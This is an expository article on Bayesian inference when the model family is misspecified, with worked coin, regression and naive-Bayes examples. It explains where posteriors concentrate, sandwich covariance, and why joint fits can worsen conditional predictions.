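# Bayesian posteriors when the model is wrong, and when their conditional predictions can be trusted

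## Joint models, conditional predictions and what makes a model wrong

Bayesian inference is a way of learning from data in which an analyst expresses uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and revises that distribution as observations come in. The analyst first chooses a model family, a set of probability distributions for the data indexed by a parameter θ, and then a prior p(θ), which spreads probability over the values of θ before any data arrive. Each value of θ gives the observed data D some probability p(D | θ), which statisticians call the likelihood of θ. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior:

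p(θ | D) = p(θ) p(D | θ) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(θ) p(D | θ) dθ

The denominator is the same for every θ and only makes the posterior add up to one. If θ can take only finitely many values, the integral is a sum.

The usual justification of Bayes' rule assumes that some member of the model family produced the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, spells out the assumptions that the prior encodes the user's beliefs exactly and that the likelihood matches how the data arose, or at least how the user believes they arose. These assumptions almost never hold in practice. Analysts apply the rule anyway, so they need to know what the posterior does when the assumptions fail and when its predictions can be trusted.

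Suppose, for example, that the analyst assumes a coin's probability of heads, θ, is either 0.4 or 0.8, and gives each value a prior probability of one half. Four tosses come up heads, heads, tails, heads. This sequence has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0384 if θ = 0.4, and 0.1024 if θ = 0.8. Since the priors are equal, the posterior odds are 0.1024 to 0.0384, or 8 to 3, in favor of 0.8. The posterior probability is therefore 8/11 (about 0.73) for θ = 0.8 and 3/11 for θ = 0.4.

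### Predicting with one value or with the average

The analyst can now forecast the next toss by picking a single value, say the more probable one, and predicting heads with probability 0.8. This is a plug-in prediction. The alternative is to let every value predict and to average the predictions with the posterior as weights, which gives the predictive distribution for a new observation ỹ:

p(ỹ | D) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

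For the coin, this comes to 0.4 × 3/11 + 0.8 × 8/11, or about 0.69. The two forecasts nearly agree when the posterior is concentrated around one value, but they can differ a good deal while it is still spread out.

The averaged forecast need not belong to the family. Here it gives heads a probability of 0.69, which is neither 0.4 nor 0.8. Allowing every bias between 0 and 1 would not fully remove the discrepancy, because the tosses are independent under every member of the family but dependent under the averaged forecast. A first head is evidence for the value 0.8 and so raises the probability of a second. The averaged probability of two heads in a row is therefore 0.51, whereas a coin with a fixed bias of 0.69 would give 0.48. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, attribute some of the worst failures of Bayesian prediction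 to this gap between the average and the distributions that go into it.

### Log loss and KL divergence

One score for comparing forecasts is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) a forecast gave to what then happened. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave heads a probability of 0.8 loses 0.22 if the coin lands heads and 1.61 if it lands tails. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, prefer this score partly because, under regularity conditions, it is the only one that is both proper and local. A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. But the log loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a few surprising observations can dominate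 a comparison.

Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a possibility the analyst left out. The table gives the expected log loss per toss of four forecasts. Its last column is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to each forecast, which is the expected extra log loss from predicting with that forecast instead of the true distribution.

| Forecast probability of heads | Expected log loss | KL divergence |
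|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (the truth) | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.754 | 0.081 |
| 0.80 | 0.778 | 0.105 |
| 0.69 (posterior average after four tosses) | 0.691 | 0.018 |

The KL divergence from a true distribution p* to a forecast q is the expectation, under p*, of log p*(y) − log q(y). The first term is the same for every forecast, so, as Grünwald and van Ommen point out, the difference in KL divergence between two members of a family equals their difference in expected log loss. An analyst who does not know p* can therefore estimate from data which member is closer to it, but not how close. In the table, the average also does better than both of the values that went into it, which is possible only because it lies outside the family.

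### Models with inputs

Most prediction problems have inputs, unlike coin tosses. For example, a doctor sees a test result x and wants the probability of a disease y. A joint, or generative, model is a family p(x, y | θ) that describes inputs and outcomes together. A conditional, or discriminative, model is a family p(y | x, θ) that describes outcomes given inputs, but not how the inputs arise.

Every joint model has a conditional model inside it, which one obtains by dividing by the probability of the input:

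p(y | x, θ) = p(x, y | θ) / p(x | θ), where p(x | θ) = Σ p(x, y | θ), summed over y

Suppose that under some value of θ, 10% of patients have the disease, 90% of the sick test positive, and 20% of the healthy do too. The probability that a patient is sick and tests positive is 0.09, and the probability that a patient is healthy and tests positive is 0.18. The total probability of a positive result is therefore 0.27, and the probability of disease given a positive result is 0.09/0.27, or one third. This conditional probability does not determine the joint distribution, because many joint distributions give the same one third but differ in how common positive results are.

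*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) is the best-known comparison of the two approaches. It compares naive Bayes, a joint model that treats the input features as independent within each class, with logistic regression, a conditional model in which the log odds of a class are a weighted sum of the inputs. Logistic regression had the lower error given enough data, but naive Bayes could approach its own, higher limiting error with much less data. Either could therefore be more accurate, depending on the size of the training set.

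However, an analyst with a joint family p(x, y | θ) can derive p(y | x, θ) from it and judge each θ only by how well it predicts outcomes from inputs. Salojärvi, Puolamäki and colleagues (2008), in *Inference with Discriminative Posterior*, treat this as a choice of utility, that is, of what the analyst wants to get right. For conditional predictions, the log loss is −log p(y | x, θ), and the KL divergence averages over inputs, weighted by how often they actually occur. A moderate error at a rare input therefore adds little to the average, but a forecast that gives almost no probability to what happens there can still dominate it, because the loss has no upper limit.

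### When no member of the family is true

A family is correctly specified if some value θ* gives exactly the distribution that the data came from, and misspecified if no value does. Jewson deliberately leaves open where the fault lies, so an outlier may be a bad measurement or may come from a component of the process that the model omits.

A joint family makes more assumptions than the conditional family derived from it, so it can be wrong in more ways. Suppose the test measures the level x of some substance in the blood instead of giving a yes-or-no result, and the joint family makes x normally distributed among the sick and among the healthy, with different means and the same spread. The log odds of disease given x are then of the form a + bx, which is logistic regression. If the real levels are skewed but the risk still follows a logistic curve, the joint family is misspecified but the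 conditional family is not. If the risk instead levels off below 1 at high x, both are misspecified.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, hold that every model used in social science is false, and that an analyst with enough data, often only a moderate amount, could reject any of them as confidently as desired. Misspecified models also occur in the natural sciences. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018) discusses a formula that meteorologists use to relate a tropical storm's highest wind speed Y to its lowest pressure X, Y = α(1010 − X)ⁿ plus an error term. The formula rests on physically impossible idealisations, so a researcher knows before collecting any data that no choice of α and n gives the true relationship.

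More data help with only one part of the problem, the influence of the prior. Suppose the analyst who allowed the values 0.4 and 0.8 for a coin whose real bias is 0.6 starts with prior odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of 0.8. If a thousand tosses bring 600 heads, the likelihood favours 0.4 by about 17 billion to 1. The data have then far outweighed the prior, and the posterior odds are about 17 million to 1 for 0.4. The philosopher Patrick Suppes had this effect in mind when he wrote that a well-designed experiment will "swamp divergent prior distributions" (quoted in Sprenger 2019, *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*).

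But the analyst is now almost certain of 0.4 and predicts heads with that probability, although the coin lands heads six times in ten. This forecast, made after a thousand tosses, has a KL divergence of 0.081, which is worse than the 0.018 that an unprejudiced analyst had after four. Further tosses would only make the analyst more certain of 0.4, because it is the pseudo-true parameter, the member of the family closest to the truth in KL divergence. An error in the likelihood grows with the data, because the likelihood enters the posterior with every observation, while the prior enters only once. For this reason, Jewson considers a wrong likelihood more troublesome than a wrong prior in models with finitely many parameters.

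The Bayesian calculation itself also doesn't reveal that the model is wrong. Gelman and Shalizi recall Joseph Doob's classical theorem that a posterior converges on the truth with prior probability one if the prior's support contains the truth. An agent who reasons only by Bayes' rule from a misspecified family of models still expects the theorem to apply, and assigns probability zero to the data sets on which it would fail.

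For a coin, the obvious fix is to allow every bias. But in general, Hoff and Wakefield (2012) point out in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, a family that is safe against misspecification must cover nearly all probability distributions, and the larger the family, the harder it is to state a prior that expresses anyone's actual beliefs about it. Adding a single catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", does not help much either. Sprenger notes that an analyst who is sure the listed hypotheses are idealisations would have to put nearly all the probability on the catch-all, and could then no longer tell the listed ones apart.

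### The M-open setting

So analysts often keep a family that they know to be wrong. In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith classified problems by how the list of candidate models, M, relates to the truth. Yao (2019) restates the scheme in *Bayesian Aggregation*. In an M-closed problem, the true process is on the list, but nobody knows which entry it is. In an M-complete problem, the analyst has a fuller model of the truth in mind but works with the simpler ones on the list because they are easier to compute with or explain. In an M-open problem, the truth is not on the list and the analyst cannot write it down, for lack of time, expertise or computing power.

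The boundary between M-complete and M-open is less firm than this suggests. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that statisticians do not fully agree on the definitions, and that anyone proving a theorem about large samples has to posit a true process, which makes the working assumption M-complete even for methods meant for M-open use. Simulations have the same difficulty, because the experimenters know the true model even when they exclude it from the candidates, as in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026). That paper keeps the label M-open because its method never uses an explicit model of the truth. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) adopts a subjectivist version, in which the family fails to capture the beliefs the analyst would hold after unlimited reflection,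 rather than the process that generated the data. Jewson's usage is the loosest and covers any updating by Bayes' rule with a model that the analyst knows to be misspecified, which is all that most results about wrong families require.

### What the posterior probability of a false hypothesis could mean

In the M-open setting, posterior probabilities are hard to interpret. On the standard reading, p(θ | D) is the probability that θ is the true value. But *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* shows that if the analyst knows every member of the family is false, the axioms of probability require each member to have probability zero. A prior of zero stays at zero whatever the data. Gelman and Shalizi make a similar point about the whole family: most statisticians do not believe their models, so their prior belief in all of Θ, the set of parameter values, is 0 and not 1.

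The probability cannot simply be attached to a different statement, such as "0.4 is the best value on the list". Unlike the hypothesis that the coin's bias is 0.4, that statement does not give a probability for the next toss, so there is no likelihood to put into Bayes' rule. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* therefore keeps the hypotheses but reinterprets the probability of θ as the probability that θ is the member of the family closest to the truth. Sprenger instead interprets all the probabilities as the degrees of belief that the analyst would hold on the supposition that the family contained the truth. Gelman and Shalizi regard the prior as a device for stabilising estimates, and they rely on checking the fitted model against data, for instance by simulating new data sets from it and looking for systematic differences from the real one. Another proposal justifies the posterior as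 the solution of an optimisation problem, without appealing to truth.

These accounts make it reasonable to compute a posterior from a false family, but they give much less assurance about its forecasts. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) interprets a model's posterior probability as the probability that it is the most useful one in the family, and warns that a value near one may only mean that the model is less useless than the rest. The coin analyst, whose odds favor 0.4 by millions to one, is in that position. Sprenger compares the user of such a model to an engineer who computes the path of a cannonball without air resistance. The calculation is informative, but how far to rely on it depends on what the model left out and what the engineer needs to know.

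Purpose matters most in the closest-to-the-truth reading, because closeness requires a measure and the measure depends on the goal. In the storm example, someone designing a structure to withstand high winds would want the curve with the smallest maximum error, while another goal could call for a different curve from the same family. When a model has inputs x and outcomes y, closeness can be measured to the joint distribution of x and y or to the conditional distribution of y given x. The doctor with the blood test needs only the conditional distribution, so the question is whether a family that is wrong about the joint distribution can still predict y from x.

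## Where the posterior settles and how wide it is

As data accumulate, the posterior over a wrong family usually gathers around the member closest to the truth in KL divergence. To see why, take two parameter values θ₁ and θ₂ and n independent observations y₁, …, yₙ. Bayes' rule gives

log [p(θ₁ | D) / p(θ₂ | D)] = log [p(θ₁) / p(θ₂)] + Σ [log p(yᵢ | θ₁) − log p(yᵢ | θ₂)]

If the observations come from a distribution p*, then by the law of large numbers the average of the n terms in the sum approaches their expectation under p*, which is

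KL(p*, θ₂) − KL(p*, θ₁)

KL(p*, θ) is the divergence from the truth to member θ. The log posterior ratio grows roughly like n times the difference between the two divergences, so the ratio itself grows or shrinks exponentially in n.

For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the divergences of 0.4 and 0.8 differ by 0.02356 per toss. Over a thousand tosses, the log likelihood ratio of 0.4 to 0.8 therefore averages 23.56, which corresponds to about 17 billion, the factor that outweighed the stubborn prior. A run gives this factor only if it has exactly 600 heads. Each head lowers the log ratio by 0.69 and each tail raises it by 1.10, so its standard deviation after n tosses is about 0.88√n. After a thousand tosses that is 28, which is larger than the average, and the likelihood still favours 0.8, the worse value, in about one run in five. After 10,000 tosses it does so in fewer than one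 run in 200.

### From two members to a whole family

If the family is finite and has a single best member, the law of large numbers is enough to show that the posterior concentrates on that member. An infinite family needs further conditions, because some poor members may fit any given data set well by chance, and because the prior may put too little probability near the best member.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gave an early general result. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set called the asymptotic carrier, which depends on the model family, on where the prior puts its probability and on the true distribution. This set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but it may contain several points when the model is wrong, and the posterior need not converge to any fixed distribution over them.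 *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gave conditions under which the posterior settles on one point even though the model is wrong. For exponential families, which include the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions, this happens under mild assumptions.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, treated much larger families, such as sets of curves, and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates. They require the prior to put enough probability on members close to the best one, meaning those whose KL divergence is only slightly above the minimum and whose log likelihood ratio to the best member is small on average. They also limit the richness of the family by requiring that a limited number of sets cover the members at any given distance from the best one, and that the data can rule out each of these sets.

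The condition on the prior is the usual one for a correct model, with the best member in place of the truth. The condition on richness is harder to meet. Statisticians can measure the richness of a correct model with the Hellinger distance, a standard distance between distributions, but this may not work when the model is wrong. Even the family of normal distributions with known variance then needs a more complicated measure.

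There is also a requirement that a correct model meets automatically. For every θ, the expected likelihood ratio

E*[p(y | θ) / p(y | θ*)]

must be finite, where E* is the expectation under the true distribution and θ* is the pseudo-true parameter. If θ* is the truth, its density cancels and the expectation is at most 1. If the model is wrong, the expectation can be larger than 1 or even infinite. Suppose the family consists of normal distributions with mean θ and variance 1, and the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. The best member is θ* = 0, yet the expected ratio for θ = 1 is about 4.5.

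When the model is correct, the proof relies on the square root of the likelihood ratio having an expectation below 1 for every wrong member. Its expectation over n observations therefore shrinks to zero as n grows, which limits how much posterior probability the wrong members can keep. In the normal example, the expected square root for θ = 1 is 1.28, so this argument fails. Kleijn and van der Vaart instead use a smaller power, such as the eighth root, which has an expectation of 0.97. The difficulty mostly disappears for convex families, which contain every mixture of their own members, because the expected ratio never exceeds 1 and the best member, if there is one, is unique.

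Settling on the best member can be satisfactory, because that member can get the centre of the forecast right even when it gets the shape wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider regression, in which y is an unknown function of x plus an error. Suppose the analyst assumes normal errors, but the real errors have some other distribution with mean zero, do not depend on x and do not have very heavy tails. If the true function is among the candidates, the posterior still settles on it. If the analyst instead assumes errors with a Laplace distribution (two exponential curves back to back), the posterior settles on the function that gives the median of y, even if the real errors have heavy tails.

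In other cases the best member is of little use. Jewson points out that the pseudo-true parameter is sensitive to outliers and to the tails of the model, because the log loss has no upper limit. Suppose 99% of readings vary around 0 with variance 1, and recording errors put the other 1% near 100. Among normal distributions with variance 1, the closest to this mixture has mean 1. The posterior settles there, one standard deviation from the centre of the 99%.

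### When two members tie

If two members of the model are equally close to the truth, the log ratio has no drift and moves only by chance. *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (van Ommen, 2015) gives the example of a fair coin for which the analyst allows only 0.2 and 0.8 as the probability of heads, with equal prior probabilities. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. The log odds are therefore a random walk with steps of ln 4, or 1.39, and depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

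After 100 tosses this difference has a standard deviation of 10, and 4 to the power 10 is about a million, so odds near a million to one in either direction are ordinary. The odds are at least that extreme in about 37% of runs, and at least 256 to 1 in about three quarters. An analyst looking at the posterior would conclude that the question is settled, even though neither value is better than the other.

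The point with the higher posterior probability also keeps changing. This kind of random walk crosses zero for as long as the tossing continues, but at longer and longer intervals. On average the lead changes three or four times in the first 100 tosses and only about 39 times in the first 10,000. Between changes the posterior is nearly always concentrated on one point. This is a simple case in which Berk's asymptotic carrier contains two points and the posterior does not converge.

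The data make the forecast worse. Before the first toss, the forecast probability of heads is the average of 0.2 and 0.8, which is 0.5, the true value. After 100 tosses, the forecast is usually close to 0.2 or 0.8, with a KL divergence of about 0.22 from the truth.

Kleijn and van der Vaart give a similar example in which the model allows only normal distributions with means at most −1 or at least 1, but the true mean is 0. They consider exact ties somewhat artificial. Near-ties are more plausible, and they behave much like exact ties until there is a lot of data. If the coin's real bias is 0.51, then 0.8 is the better value, but after 2,500 tosses the posterior still favours 0.2 in about 15% of runs, usually by an enormous factor.

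Van Ommen points out that misspecification slows the posterior's convergence on the best member of the family, even when that member is clearly better than the others. If the coin's real bias is 0.8, the chance that 0.2 fits the data at least as well as 0.8 after 50 tosses is about two in a million. If the real bias is 0.6, the chance is about one in ten. Allowing every bias between 0.2 and 0.8 removes the problem for the coin, but some very large families contain so many poor members that the posterior never settles on the best one.

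### The shape of the posterior in large samples

Once the posterior has gathered around a single point, it usually looks like a normal distribution. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which goes back to Laplace and takes its name from work by Sergei Bernstein in 1917 and Richard von Mises in 1931, makes this precise for correct models. Suppose that the density changes smoothly with θ, that the true value lies in the interior of the parameter set, that the data can tell it apart from distant values, and that the prior density is continuous and positive there. Then for large n the posterior is approximately

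N(θ̂, I⁻¹/n)

where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate and I is the Fisher information, the average information about θ in one observation. The largest difference between the probabilities that the posterior and this normal distribution give to any set goes to zero. The prior has dropped out.

Under the theorem, a central 95% credible interval is also a 95% confidence interval in large samples. It contains 95% of the posterior probability, and the procedure that produces it captures the parameter in 95% of repeated data sets.

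For wrong models, earlier work had described where the posterior gathers and how its mean behaves, but not the whole distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior is still approximately normal:

N(θ̂, H⁻¹/n)

Here θ̂ still maximises the likelihood and approaches θ*, and H is the curvature of the KL divergence at θ*. Most of the conditions resemble those for correct models, but some are stronger. The expected likelihood ratio must be finite for θ near θ*. The slope of the log-likelihood near θ* must have a bound with finite exponential moments, which rules out heavy-tailed data for some families. The tests that separate θ* from distant values must work against reweighted versions of the family's distributions, which match the originals only if the model is correct.

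The condition on exponential moments is sometimes too strong. In *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023) found that it fails for models in which physical equations transform an unobserved random function before noise is added. They proved a version of the theorem that instead places conditions on how the log-likelihood behaves near θ* and away from it. This version also covers dependent observations.

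The approximation needs enough data for the number of parameters. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) describes a known bound on its error that is small when the cube of the number of parameters is small compared with n. With ten parameters, n must be well over a thousand for the bound to be small.

The closest member must also lie in the interior of the parameter set. Suppose the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the family allows only means of 1 or more. The closest member is then at the edge, θ* = 1, where the slope of the KL divergence is positive rather than zero. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the posterior shrinks toward this edge at the rate 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. After 100 observations, its standard deviation is about 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the unrestricted family, which contains the true distribution.

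### The sandwich covariance

A wrong model thus leaves the posterior centred on a good estimate of θ*, but its width no longer matches the error of that estimate. The explanation involves two quantities, which are easiest to see with a single parameter. The score is the derivative of log p(y | θ) with respect to θ, and it measures how strongly one observation pulls the estimate up or down. At θ* the pulls average to zero. Define

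H = −E*[∂² log p(y | θ) / ∂θ²] and J = E*[(∂ log p(y | θ) / ∂θ)²], both at θ = θ*

H, the curvature, measures how sharply the expected log loss rises as θ moves away from θ*. J, the variance of the score, measures how much the pull on θ varies from one observation to the next. With several parameters, both are matrices, and J also records how the pulls on different parameters vary together.

For a given n, the posterior's width depends only on H. Near its peak, the log-likelihood is approximately a parabola with curvature nH, so its exponential is approximately a normal density with variance 1/(nH).

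The error of the estimate depends on J as well. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value at which the scores in the sample add up to zero. A first-order expansion around θ* gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ H⁻¹ × (average score at θ*)

The average score has variance J/n, so θ̂ has variance H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n. This is called the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. Papers use different letters for H and J. *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) uses V for the curvature and D for the variance of the score, while Bochkina does the reverse.

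If the model is correct, H and J are equal and the sandwich reduces to H⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher information. The second derivative of log p equals p″/p minus the square of the score, where p″ is the second derivative of the density with respect to θ. When the data come from p, the expectation of p″/p is the integral of p″, which is zero because a density integrates to 1. This leaves H = J. When the data come from some other distribution, p no longer cancels in the expectation, and H and J can differ.

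The posterior would have the right width if H and J were equal, as the model implies they are. The analyst can estimate J from the data by calculating the scores and measuring how much they vary, but Bayes' rule makes no separate use of this information. Statisticians have devised several ways to use it.

Bochkina describes the sandwich as the lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimates of θ* when the true distribution is unknown. A posterior narrower than the sandwich therefore implies more precision than any such estimate could have. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the posterior mean and median also have the sandwich as their large-sample covariance, so using either instead of θ̂ gives no more precision in large samples.

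Koers and colleagues give a practical example from cosmology. Researchers who study the early universe often replace a complicated model with a normal approximation. Published estimates of the universe's rate of expansion have error bars that do not overlap, and if those error bars come from misspecified models, it is hard to tell whether the estimates really conflict. In the models that Koers and colleagues analyse, the normal approximation has the correct means and covariances, and the posterior settles on the true parameter, but its intervals can still be too narrow or too wide.

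### A normal model with the wrong variance

A simple example, also from Kleijn and van der Vaart, fits a normal model with unknown mean θ and variance fixed at 1 to data that are really normal with variance σ². The pseudo-true parameter is the true mean, whatever σ² is. The score is y − θ, so J = σ², while H = 1. With a flat prior, the posterior for θ is normal around the sample mean with standard deviation 1/√n, but the sample mean has standard deviation σ/√n.

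The nominal 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on each side. If σ² = 4, that is only 0.98 times the sample mean's true standard deviation, so the interval contains the true mean about 67% of the time. If σ² = 1/4, it is 3.92 times the standard deviation, and the interval almost always contains the true mean. The table gives the figures for 100 observations.

| | Data variance 1/4 | Data variance 1 | Data variance 4 |
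|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior standard deviation of θ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Actual standard deviation of the sample mean | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Coverage of the nominal 95% interval for the mean | 99.99% | 95% | 67% |
| Standard deviation of the forecast for a new observation | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Actual standard deviation of a new observation | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

More data does not improve the coverage, because both standard deviations shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The coverage falls toward zero as σ² grows.

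One remedy is to make the variance a parameter too. The posterior for the mean then has the right width in large samples, even if the data are not normal, but the posterior for the variance may still have the wrong width. For example, if the data follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, the standard deviation of the estimated variance across data sets is about 1.6 times what the normal model implies. The posterior for the variance is then too narrow, and its nominal 95% interval covers the true variance about 78% of the time.

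### Uncertainty about θ and the spread of the prediction

The posterior's width measures uncertainty about θ. A forecast for a new observation must also include the variation of that observation. In the example with the variance fixed at 1, the predictive distribution is normal around the sample mean with variance 1 + 1/n, where 1 is the model's variance for a single observation and 1/n is the posterior variance of θ.

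With 100 observations, the forecast has variance 1.01 whether the data have variance 4 or 1/4. As n grows, the forecast's variance approaches 1 rather than the true variance. A nominal 95% interval for a new observation contains it about 67% of the time when the data have variance 4, and almost always when they have variance 1/4. Intervals for the mean have the same coverage, but the two errors have different sources and need different remedies.

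Correcting the posterior for θ so that its variance matches the sandwich variance, 4/n, gives the interval for the mean the right coverage. But with 100 observations, the correction raises the variance of the forecast only from 1.01 to 1.04, when it should be about 4. The KL divergence from the truth to the forecast, averaged over data sets of that size, falls from 0.81 to 0.77. A forecast with the same centre and a variance of 4.04 would reduce it to 0.005.

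Averaging over the posterior cannot correct a fixed variance that is too small, because the variance it adds vanishes as the data accumulate. It also cannot correct a fixed variance that is too large, because averaging over θ only adds to the variance of the individual model distributions. Van Ommen notes the same lower bound in linear regression, where the forecast variance at any input x is at least the model's fixed error variance.

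## Why fitting the joint distribution can spoil the conditional prediction

When a family describes inputs x and outcomes y together, the posterior usually settles on the member closest to the true joint distribution. That member need not be the best one for predicting y from x. To see why, write both the truth and the model as a distribution for x times a distribution for y given x. The log ratio of truth to model then splits into two parts:

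log [p*(x, y) / p(x, y | θ)] = log [p*(y | x) / p(y | x, θ)] + log [p*(x) / p(x | θ)]

Averaging over the true distribution turns each log ratio into a KL divergence:

joint KL(θ) = conditional KL(θ) + input KL(θ)

The conditional KL measures how badly member θ predicts y from x, and the input KL measures how badly it describes the inputs. The joint posterior concentrates where the sum of the two is smallest, even if another member has a smaller conditional KL. Salojärvi and colleagues use this identity to show that, if no member of the family is true, maximising the joint likelihood generally gives worse conditional predictions than maximising the conditional likelihood.

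The two terms conflict only if the family is wrong and the same parameters affect both. If some member of the family is true, it makes both terms zero. If separate parameters govern the inputs and y given x, the best value of each set does not depend on the other. But in many joint models, the two parts share parameters. In the blood-test model with normally distributed levels, the means of the sick and the healthy affect both how common each level is and how steeply the risk rises with it.

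### An input counted twice

Suppose y is a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. The first input x₁ equals y with probability 0.8, and the second input x₂ is a copy of x₁. The analyst does not know about the copying and uses a family in which the two inputs are independent given y and each equals y with probability θ. If both inputs are 1, member θ gives y = 1 the probability

θ² / (θ² + (1 − θ)²)

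The joint fit, which maximises the joint likelihood, gives θ = 0.8, because each input equals y 80% of the time. With this value, the model's predicted probability that y = 1 when both inputs are 1 is 0.64/0.68 = 16/17, or about 0.94. The true probability is 0.8, because the second input copies the first and so adds no information. The first input raises the odds on y = 1 to 4 to 1, and the model wrongly multiplies them by 4 again for the second.

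The conditional fit, which maximises the probability of the outcomes given the inputs, goes to θ = 2/3. Each input then multiplies the odds by only 2, so the two together give odds of 4 to 1 and a forecast of exactly 0.8. The table gives the divergences in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.

| | Forecast when both inputs are 1 | Conditional KL | Input KL | Joint KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
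| Joint fit, θ = 0.8 | 0.941 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.500 |
| Conditional fit, θ = 2/3 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.588 | 0.588 |

The input KL is smaller at θ = 0.8 than at θ = 2/3 because the real inputs always agree with each other, and in the model they agree 68% of the time at 0.8 but only 56% of the time at 2/3. Moving from 2/3 to 0.8 improves the description of the inputs by 0.202 nats and worsens the prediction of y by 0.115 nats. The gain is larger than the loss, so fitting the joint distribution gives θ = 0.8, even though θ = 2/3 predicts y perfectly.

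The lecture slides *MaxEnt Models and Discriminative Estimation* (Penn) give the same example with an accuracy of 3/4, for which the joint fit predicts 9/10. The error grows with the number of copies. With five identical inputs of accuracy 0.8, the joint fit gives odds of 1,024 to 1 when the true odds are 4 to 1, and the conditional KL rises to 0.89. The conditional fit gives each input a factor of the fifth root of 4, so together they give the correct odds.

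In this example both fits give the same guess, y = x₁, which is wrong 20% of the time, and their predictions differ only in log loss. In another of Penn's examples the guess changes too. A crossing has two traffic lights. Six sevenths of the time they work, and exactly one of them is red. Otherwise they are broken and both are red. A naive Bayes model treats the lights as independent given whether they work, so its joint fit gives each working light a 1/2 probability of being red. When both are red, the weight for "working" is 6/7 × 1/4 = 6/28, and the weight for "broken" is 1/7 = 4/28. The model therefore gives a 60% probability that the lights work, although two red lights always mean that they are broken. Setting the prior probability of a breakdown to 1/2 would reduce the 60% to 20%, but the model would then badly overstate how often the lights are broken.

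### More data make the forecast worse

The joint posterior in the copied-input example concentrates more tightly around θ = 0.8 as data accumulate. The next table shows forecasts averaged over the posterior, using a flat prior on θ and data in which the inputs equal y in exactly 80% of the observations.

| Observations | Posterior mean of θ (standard deviation) | Posterior density at 0.8 relative to 2/3 | Forecast when both inputs are 1 | Conditional KL |
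|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 (0.12) | 1.5 | 0.882 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.797 (0.028) | about 6,200 | 0.938 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 0.800 (0.009) | about 10³⁸ | 0.941 | 0.114 |

After five observations the posterior is still wide enough to give weight to smaller values of θ, which bring the forecast closer to the truth. That weight disappears as the posterior narrows, so an analyst with 1,000 observations predicts worse than one with five.

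The posterior is also too narrow, because the model treats every observation as two independent readings. With 100 observations, the posterior standard deviation is 0.028, but the estimate's standard deviation across data sets is 0.04. Widening the posterior to match would hardly help the forecast, because the posterior would still be centred at 0.8.

### Approximation error and estimation error

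*An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators* (Liang and Jordan, 2008) compares joint and conditional fits for exponential families. It covers point estimates, but the comparison also applies to posteriors in large samples, because the joint posterior concentrates around the joint estimate and a posterior built from the conditional likelihood concentrates around the conditional estimate.

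Let R(θ) be the expected log loss from predicting y from x with member θ, let R* be the loss of the true conditional distribution, and let θ° be the value that the estimate θ̂ approaches as data accumulate. The excess loss is then

R(θ̂) − R* = [R(θ̂) − R(θ°)] + [R(θ°) − R*]

The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from having limited data. The second is the approximation error, which remains however much data there is. In the copied-input example, the approximation error is 0.115 for the joint fit and 0 for the conditional fit. The limit of the conditional fit minimises R over the family, so no other member can have a smaller approximation error.

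The estimation errors also behave differently. With a single parameter, an expansion around θ° gives

R(θ̂) − R(θ°) ≈ R′(θ°)(θ̂ − θ°) + ½R″(θ°)(θ̂ − θ°)²

The distance θ̂ − θ° is typically of order 1/√n. For the conditional fit, θ° minimises R, so the slope R′(θ°) is zero and only the second term is left, which is of order 1/n. The joint fit minimises a different quantity, so if the family is wrong, the slope of R at the joint fit's limit is generally not zero, and the first term, of order 1/√n, dominates. Liang and Jordan confirmed both rates in simulations with four binary variables, with one of the true interactions left out of the fitted model.

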